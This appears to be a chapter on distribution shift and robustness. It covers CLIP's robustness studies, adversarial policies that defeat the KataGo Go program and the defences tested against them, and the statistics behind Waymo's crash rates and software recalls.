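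### How CLIP rose above the line

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training with a contrastive loss makes each image's numbers more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its numbers with those of phrases such as "a photo of a payphone" and picks the closest match. It does this without training on ImageNet's labels.

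Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the original CLIP models lost about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of this difference in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. The evidence on the first cause in the table comes from earlier work.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
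|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Train on random subsets of the same data | Lower accuracy, but the same line |
| Captions | Train on 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with either captions or class labels | Roughly the same line for both |
| Wording of the phrases | Try more than a hundred combinations | No real gain |
| Contrastive loss | Use similar losses on ImageNet photographs without text | Little or no gain |

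The fifth was the variety of the training images. The team took 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that were known to make CLIP robust, and trained a network on the images alone. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Fang and colleagues conclude that language helps mainly because it lets developers use varied images without labelling them by hand.

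Captions may also have some direct effect. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs, paintings and drawings. Both became more robust as the mixture became more varied, but CLIP was consistently more robust than the classifiers. The team attributes this difference to CLIP's richer captions.

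Part of CLIP's advantage may also come from how the models are compared. Models trained on ImageNet have seen images much like the original test set, which raises their accuracy on that set and makes their drop on new photographs look larger. Miller and colleagues saw signs of this when they used ImageNet models, without further training, to classify a different set of small photographs. These models lost less accuracy on a re-collected version of that set than models trained on the original did.

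### Did broad data make the unfamiliar familiar?

CLIP's strong results on supposedly out-of-distribution tests may not show that it is robust, because the test images may have been within its training distribution. A drawing of a dog is unfamiliar to a model trained only on photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which has many drawings.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether near-copies of test images in the training data explain CLIP's advantage. LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. The team removed 8.3 million LAION images that resembled a test drawing more closely than anything in ImageNet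 did, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% predicted by the line for ImageNet models, so near-copies explain little of the advantage.

But millions of other drawings were still in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a filter to separate photographs from renditions (drawings, paintings and similar pictures). They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned-up test sets.

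| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random images from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The objection is largely right about drawings. When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The relative loss was about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs is unlikely to remove it.

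The evidence is less clear for photographs. The model trained only on photographs was as robust on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on LAION, so training on drawings wasn't necessary for robustness to new photographs. But the team had not removed photographs with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds from the training data, so some of these test images may also have resembled it.

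Kempf and colleagues found some transfer between image styles. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%, so the other styles alone gave less than half of the total improvement.

Training on some sketches did not always help the model recognize sketches of other classes. When the added sketches showed some of the possible answers but none of the tested classes, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches at all. The model may have learned that any sketch must show one of the classes it had seen sketched. When the added sketches showed only objects that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

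The most extreme failure was on Quickdraw, a collection of very rough doodles. One model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but 1.7% of those from classes it had seen only in other styles. The team found that the network processed doodles with partly separate internal features, so what it had learned about a class from photographs and paintings helped it little in recognising doodles of that class.

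### Beyond everyday photographs

The scores above are for models released up to about 2024 and do not show what the best models of 2026 can do. High scores on ImageNetV2 would also be harder to interpret now, because its images have been public since 2019 and a model trained on much of the web may have seen them or very similar ones.

Progress on photographs may not carry over to images that look nothing like them. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, May 2026) compared two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue. One showed ordinary stained tissue, and the other recorded how much infrared light the tissue absorbed in ten bands, which reveals its proteins, fats and other chemistry. The team trained the same standard network to detect tumours in each kind of image, then tested it on patients whose images were not used in training.

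The network was right 83.9% of the time on stained tissue but only 76.4% on infrared images, although the infrared images contain more information. To check that the information was there, the team used another network to convert the infrared images into imitation stained ones. A classifier trained on the converted images reached 83.2% accuracy.

The infrared network had learned almost nothing useful about shape. When the team averaged each infrared image into a single spectrum and retrained the network, accuracy fell by less than half a point. The same averaging lowered accuracy on stained tissue by more than 20 points. Oh and colleagues argue that the spectrum was easy to learn and was enough to classify most training examples correctly, so the network had little reason to learn anything harder. A hospital marker can keep a network from learning signs of pneumonia in the same way, but the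 spectrum was a real sign of disease.

General techniques for improving robustness, most of them developed on photographs, raised accuracy to between 76.5% and 80.4%. Giving the network the imitation stained images alongside the infrared ones raised accuracy to 84.7%, but this required knowing what was missing. The margins of error are about five points or more, so the ranking of the techniques is uncertain. The training and test patients came from the same collection, so the experiment provides evidence about how well methods transfer to a new kind of image, but doesn't measure how a trained model performs in another laboratory.

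Wildlife monitoring constantly moves models to new settings, because every camera has its own view, lighting and background. In the opinion article *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that misleading claims about how well models transfer make the models hard to judge. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, O'Shea-Wheller gives the example of a model that recognises cats in stock photographs but doesn't reliably find them in the wild. Murray adds that such a model can seem very confident while working badly. They advise users to test a model in the setting where they will use it, rather than estimate its general performance from benchmarks.

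Miller and colleagues tested animal classifiers on cameras that had supplied none of the training pictures. Among models first trained on ImageNet, a straight line relating performance on the original cameras to performance on the new ones explained 88% of the variation in the latter, compared with 54% among models trained from scratch. A benchmark can therefore help a conservation team choose between pretrained models, but the team still needs labelled pictures from its own cameras to find out how often the chosen model is right.

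## How a superhuman Go program loses to unusual play

Photographs can show almost anything, so a classifier will keep receiving new kinds of image. The board game Go is far more closed. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and a program can play as many practice games as its developers can pay for. Go is therefore a good test of whether a closed domain is enough to make a learned system reliable.

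According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go programs with hand-written rules played at the level of a medium amateur, and later ones that sampled possible continuations played at the level of a strong amateur. AlphaGo, which added neural networks, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. The experiments below mostly concern KataGo, a freely available program that Wu (2019) introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

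### Learning from its own games

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, and KataGo usually plays better with more visits.

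Training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself, using search to choose the moves.
2. The policy learns to imitate the moves that the search preferred.
3. The value output learns to predict who won each game.
4. The updated network plays the next batch of games.

KataGo learned only from games it played against itself. Wu reports that it overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

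KataGo's training distribution consists of positions that arise when it plays itself. If one copy finds a simple winning trick, later versions learn to counter it. But the search spends little time on moves that the network rates as bad, so strategies built on those moves rarely appear in the games. If the ratings are wrong, training provides little data to correct them. Suppose a certain kind of position arises only after 20 particular moves, and the program plays each of them 1% of the time. The sequence then occurs about once in 10⁴⁰ games, which is too rare for any feasible amount of self-play to include it.

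Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training can fall short. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how self-play can cycle, with a program losing the ability to play well against its earlier versions.

### Average case and worst case

Let L(x) be a system's loss on a case x, for example 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The scores in earlier sections were averages over natural cases. A different measure looks only at the hardest case in some set S of allowed inputs:

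average-case loss = E[L(x)], with x drawn from the distribution p

worst-case loss = max over x in S of L(x)

If a system fails on one case in a million, its average loss is 0.000001 but its worst-case loss is 1. An opponent who knows the failing case can present it every time. This is an extreme distribution shift, because the opponent chooses the target distribution. Group DRO, one of the training methods tested on tumour slides, minimises the highest average loss among hospitals, but only those in the training data.

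In Go, the maximum runs over every strategy an opponent could follow. The usual measure is exploitability, which *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply, averaged over the players. For a Go program that plays black and white equally often, with no draws, this becomes

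exploitability = (max over opponents of the opponent's win rate) − ½

Nobody can calculate this maximum for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but any opponent that wins more than half its games against the program gives a lower bound. Superhuman play, which means beating people or strong programs, doesn't establish perfect play, which means choosing an optimal move in every legal position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) separates the two using Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough to check exactly.

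Average performance on new cases is usually the right measure for a hospital's AI, because nobody chooses the patients or scanners to defeat it. But someone who can edit the image files could create cases that defeat it. Researchers have changed the outputs of classifiers for chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images with alterations too small for a person to notice. These were laboratory tests, often with full access to the model, so they don't measure how likely such tampering is in practice.

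### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. It started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the team had to run the network, but the adversary had no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, the team moved it on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

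A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. It got KataGo to pass while a few of the adversary's stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo received no points for that area. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

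That weakness came mostly from how games were scored. A second adversary, trained against the corrected program, exposed a much more serious one. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The table shows its results against KataGo without the extra rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
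| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The adversary's 97.3% win rate there puts KataGo's exploitability at about 47 percentage points or more. Extra search cut the win rate to 72%, a drop too large to be chance, although chance could explain the difference between the last two rows. But ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

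Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single ranking of strength can describe these players. Among image classifiers, by contrast, the more accurate model was usually still more accurate on new photographs.

### The rings that KataGo misjudges

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so a rule that passes low-confidence cases to a person would have caught the error too late.

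The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. In a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer reports that in many of these positions, editing the board to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even when other tactical features stay the same. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values on two boards that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The values were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26.

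People can use the same strategy. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert won more than 90% of the games, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

Other programs share the weakness. Human players have used the ring attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It had never trained against either program, and its search still simulated KataGo's replies.

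Although Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

### Three defences

Go looks like an easy place to fix such a problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an attacker can only make legal moves, that the programs play far better than people, and that the developers knew which attack to stop. Even novices can quickly learn to defend against that attack. The team tested each of three defences first against the original adversary or earlier attacks, and then against an adversary trained to beat the defended program.

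| Defence | Win rate of earlier attacks | Win rate of a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 0% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. They later raised this to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary stopped winning, but after Tseng and colleagues trained it further, it won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits it won 27%, according to the team's project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The developers added positions from this attack to the training data too, but another version of the adversary then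 used a larger, oblong ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 network.

Another adversary beat the December 2023 network without using a ring of stones. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from capturing back. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

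For the second defence, the team alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. After nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the attacks it had trained on, as long as it used some search. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and training it took 26% as much computing as training the defended KataGo.

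The team also trained a separate adversary that played no part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the defended program's computing. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did weaken attacks trained with little computing. Every adversary in this experiment used some form of ring. The differences between the rings look minor to a person and hardly change how to defend, but what KataGo learned about one form did not carry over reliably to the next. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limited how many the program could practise on.

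The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had proposed that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own games. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best professionals, but with twice as many visits it still lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only against an equal opponent may give a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

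They found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, so a defence tested only on old attacks can look much better than it is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat this network 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional one. The mixed network was better at judging rings, but nobody retrained the adversary against it, and both networks had learned from human games. The result therefore doesn't show that the design would withstand a new attack or remove the weakness from networks trained by self-play.

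### Newer programs and a match in 2026

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of only against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several methods for two-player games, including some that use such a population. Almost all the resulting programs were harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. Even so, when each program was held fixed, an opponent trained against it eventually won more than half of their games.

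In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released a strong transformer network of their own. AI Sensei, a company that offers computer analysis of Go games, reports that the network makes fewer misreadings in complicated fights, which is an improvement in average play. But given how the earlier transformer lost, only a newly trained adversary could show whether the new network handles rings safely.

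三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo, said on a livestream that players can beat the best programs with deliberately muddled moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. This fits Wang and colleagues' findings, but the article names no games or program versions, so it is weak evidence about current programs.

A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1. The expert on Wang's team had beaten KataGo years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat it. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) describes in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*. He had five hours for the game and a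 two-stone head start, while KataGo had at most 20 seconds for each move. The expert who used the ring attack had instead given KataGo a nine-stone head start.

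## Driverless cars on public roads

Nothing limits what a driverless car can meet on a public road the way the rules of Go limit a program to legal positions on one board. Streets flood, crews close lanes and police officers direct traffic by hand. The car also has to keep making decisions while it moves.

Most of the evidence here comes from Waymo, the self-driving unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's count, they have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled its software over five kinds of error, including driving past stopped school buses and into floodwater.

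### Limiting where and when a car drives

No company can test a car in every situation, so each one limits its cars to a set of conditions called the operational design domain (ODD). Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, explains in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a domain may include local roads but not highways, or sunny days but not blizzards. Inside the domain, the car should drive safely. Outside it, nobody expects the car to keep driving, but it still has to avoid causing harm.

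Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. As NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains, a Level 4 car does all the driving itself, but only in specified areas or conditions. If something fails, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States.)

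The domain is an attempt to close an open setting, like the four-view rule in Google's mammography software. A computer can check the four-view rule completely by counting the images. Waymo can check a road's speed limit on a map and the weather in a forecast, but neither shows what will happen on that road during the trip. Although a domain can exclude snow, it can't list everything that may turn up on a dry street with a 35 mph limit.

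A large fleet also encounters rare events often. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a one-in-a-million-miles event about twice a week, while someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter one about every 83 years.

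### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, or 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports larger differences for pedestrians and cyclists but cautions that the results depend on the method.

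TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203. The two studies cover different distances, so the gap between 68% and 82% doesn't mean either is wrong.

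The independent study also has weaknesses. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. A fair comparison also requires human figures from similar places and kinds of road, because Waymo chooses where its cars drive.

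Still, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often on average is fairly strong, since an outside body reached the same conclusion. It is weaker for the current software because, as Koopman points out, the cars drove most of those miles with earlier versions. The cars could also behave poorly in one uncommon situation and still have a low average crash rate. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, which a national crash rate can't show.

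Koopman proposes a stricter standard, under which a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every situation. Taken literally, the standard could keep a car off the road for being slightly worse in one rare situation, even if the car prevented many deaths overall. The standard is easier to defend for clear-cut situations that an ordinary driver handles without trouble, such as stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights.

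### Five recalls

When a company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it files a recall with NHTSA, even if the fix is only new software. Waymo owns all the affected cars and updates them itself. The first three vehicle counts below come from Waymo's filings, and the count for the two November recalls comes from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | What happened after the first fix |
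|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed buses that were showing stop signals | More incidents |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but didn't stop | Waymo restricted driving while it developed a final remedy |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove past closure signs or between cones | Seven more entries within a month |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered lanes closed with cones | Three more entries within days |
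| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | No reported repeat by the end of November |

### School buses and a rule applied wrongly

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars drove on. The software has a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car forward.

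On this account, the software correctly recognised the bus and stopped the car, but a feature that engineers had added on purpose then overrode that decision. The buses hadn't changed, so this was not distribution shift on the road, and a detector for unfamiliar images would have found nothing wrong. The failure resembles the one in Aberdeen, where new software on the X-ray machines changed the images that the AI received. Here, one part of Waymo's software changed the predictions that another part received.

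Koopman doubts that this explains all the incidents. In many of the videos the cars don't visibly stop or slow down, so the feature had no decision to override. Waymo also worked with the Austin school district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests its software may have had trouble recognising some signals. If some buses' lights looked unlike those in the training data, the incidents involving those buses would be examples of covariate shift. The public evidence doesn't show how many incidents had each cause.

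Waymo updated its software between 5 and 17 November 2025 to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. On 20 November, the Austin school district complained of 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had told it that the software was updated, The Washington Times reports. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

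Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Koopman quotes an Austin official who counted more than 7,000 violations in total, 24 of them by Waymo. With about 200 Waymo cars in the city, that is 12 violations per 100 cars, while Koopman puts the rate for human drivers at roughly 1%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and probably meets far more buses than a private car. Violations per bus encountered would be a better measure, but Koopman doesn't have that figure.

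His point about repetition is stronger. About 98% of the drivers who received a violation did not receive a second. Waymo's cars share the same software, so one car's error can recur in any of the others until engineers correct it. A good correction also reaches every car, while a traffic fine reaches only one driver.

### Floodwater, cones and a hidden officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt. Floods on fast roads are probably rare in the training data, so distribution shift may have contributed. But the software had detected the danger and responded wrongly, so better out-of-distribution detection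 alone would not have saved the car.

The freeway incidents are more likely to involve unfamiliar input. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. One passenger said the trouble began as the car approached a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026).

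According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first failure could well be distribution shift, since crews arrange signs and cones differently at every site, although a model can also miss a familiar sign. The second would be a fault in how the software ranks hazards, which is closer to the school-bus error.

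In June Waymo installed software that was better at recognising construction zones and gave them higher priority. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes cars entering closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but a few days later three cars entered lanes marked with cones. According to Rivers, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder the next day, trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

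The recall over hand signals has a different cause. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. An intersection with no officer in view is a familiar sight, but the right action depended on what the car's sensors had picked up a moment earlier. A system could therefore handle each image well on its own and still make this mistake.

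### How one mistake leads to the next

A driverless car's actions affect what its cameras record next, whereas a mammography AI that misreads one woman's images doesn't change the next woman's. The car's own mistakes can therefore cause a covariate shift. If it drifts towards the kerb, its cameras record a view of the road that careful human drivers rarely produce, so a system trained on their driving has few examples of how to recover.

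Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get for a system trained to imitate an expert. Let ε be the chance that the system makes a mistake at any one step, measured in the situations that the expert's driving produces. Over T steps, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most

ε × T²

The square arises because an early mistake can make every later step go wrong. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. If it comes at step 1, all T steps may go wrong; if it comes at step 2, T − 1 steps may, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2, which is never more than ε × T².

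Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and ε is 1 in 10,000. The table gives the average number of wrong decisions.

| Length of drive | Decisions | If the car recovers at once | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 0.1 | 48 |

On a drive ten times as long, a car that recovers from its mistakes makes ten times as many, while one that doesn't recover makes nearly a hundred times as many. An ordinary test on recorded human driving can't distinguish the two cars, because it measures only ε.

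The usual remedy is to let the system drive, in simulation or with a person ready to take over, and record the situations it gets into. An expert then labels the right action for each, and developers add these examples to the training data, which now includes situations caused by the system's own mistakes. If the system learns to recover quickly, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T, the number of time steps in the drive.

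The formula is a worst case, and real cars constantly correct small drifts. It is also unclear how much of Waymo's system learns by imitation. Koopman speculates that a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one network goes from sensor data to driving decisions, may have made the recent faults harder to fix. But the construction-zone incidents do show how one wrong choice can lead to many unfamiliar inputs. Once a car has passed the cones, it is on a closed road among workers and machines, where people rarely drive. Part of Waymo's June remedy addressed this by making a car slow down when it detects that it may already be in a construction zone.

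### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a car fails in a share p of its encounters with some event, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in N encounters is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So after N encounters without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that

p is below about 3/N

Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week, according to Education Week (2026). If the cars have 3,000 encounters a week, a week without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. At that limit, the cars would still pass about three buses illegally each week. Twenty school weeks without a failure would lower the limit to 1 in 20,000. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in a million would take three million failure-free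 encounters, or 1,000 weeks.

Waymo's record since March 2026 is weaker evidence than this, because the company reports that it has received no citations, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting one. If cameras and police catch only one failure in ten, the limit after 20 weeks becomes 1 in 2,000.

Rarer events are much harder to test. Suppose the fleet meets a flooded fast road once in every ten million miles. At two million miles a week, that is about ten encounters a year. After a year with no failures, the cars could still be failing in about a quarter of such encounters. (The 3/N rule gives 30%, but it is slightly too high when N is this small.)

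Developers can stage floods on a test track or simulate thousands of them, which increases N quickly. But the limit then applies only to floods like the ones they staged or simulated, and it isn't guaranteed to hold for real floods that differ in depth, lighting or traffic.

Miles driven before a software update may also not show how a car will behave after it. By July 2025 Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles. The feature behind the school-bus errors was already in the software, but by Waymo's account it caused no trouble until the August update. That update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Earlier encounters with buses are still useful evidence if an update does not affect the relevant behaviour, but here a change to the predictions altered the behaviour of another part of the software.

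### Stopping the car or asking a person

A moving car needs a safe action within seconds, whereas a screening programme can wait for human readers to take over. Stopping works well in front of a school bus or at the edge of floodwater, but a car that stops in a fast freeway lane may cause a crash.

A stopped car can also get help from remote staff, who give the software information or advice but do not normally drive the car. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote worker in Michigan gave a Waymo car wrong information, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. The car had correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children, and its software prompted the worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

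Here the car's first action was right, but the human fallback overruled it. The mistaken "No" put children at risk, which was worse than the short wait a mistaken "Yes" would have caused, so a single answer was a poor reason to drive on. Koopman suggests treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, whatever its lights are doing. This would cause some needless waits, but the software would no longer have to read the signals correctly or rely on a remote worker to do so.

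Remote staff also can't help unless the software requests help or someone notices the problem. The software won't request help with a closed ramp it fails to detect. After the spring incidents, Waymo made more remote help available to cars that had entered a construction zone, but those cars were already in danger.

The company can also shrink the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive. Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that such restrictions are hard to get right because nobody can track every hazard in real time. He says quick fixes failed for floods, school buses and construction zones, though he gives no details of the later floods. In the construction case, a map of planned closures could not protect the cars from closures that weren't on it. Leaving freeways altogether is much more reliable, since the cars no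 longer need to recognise a closed freeway lane, but it ends a useful service.

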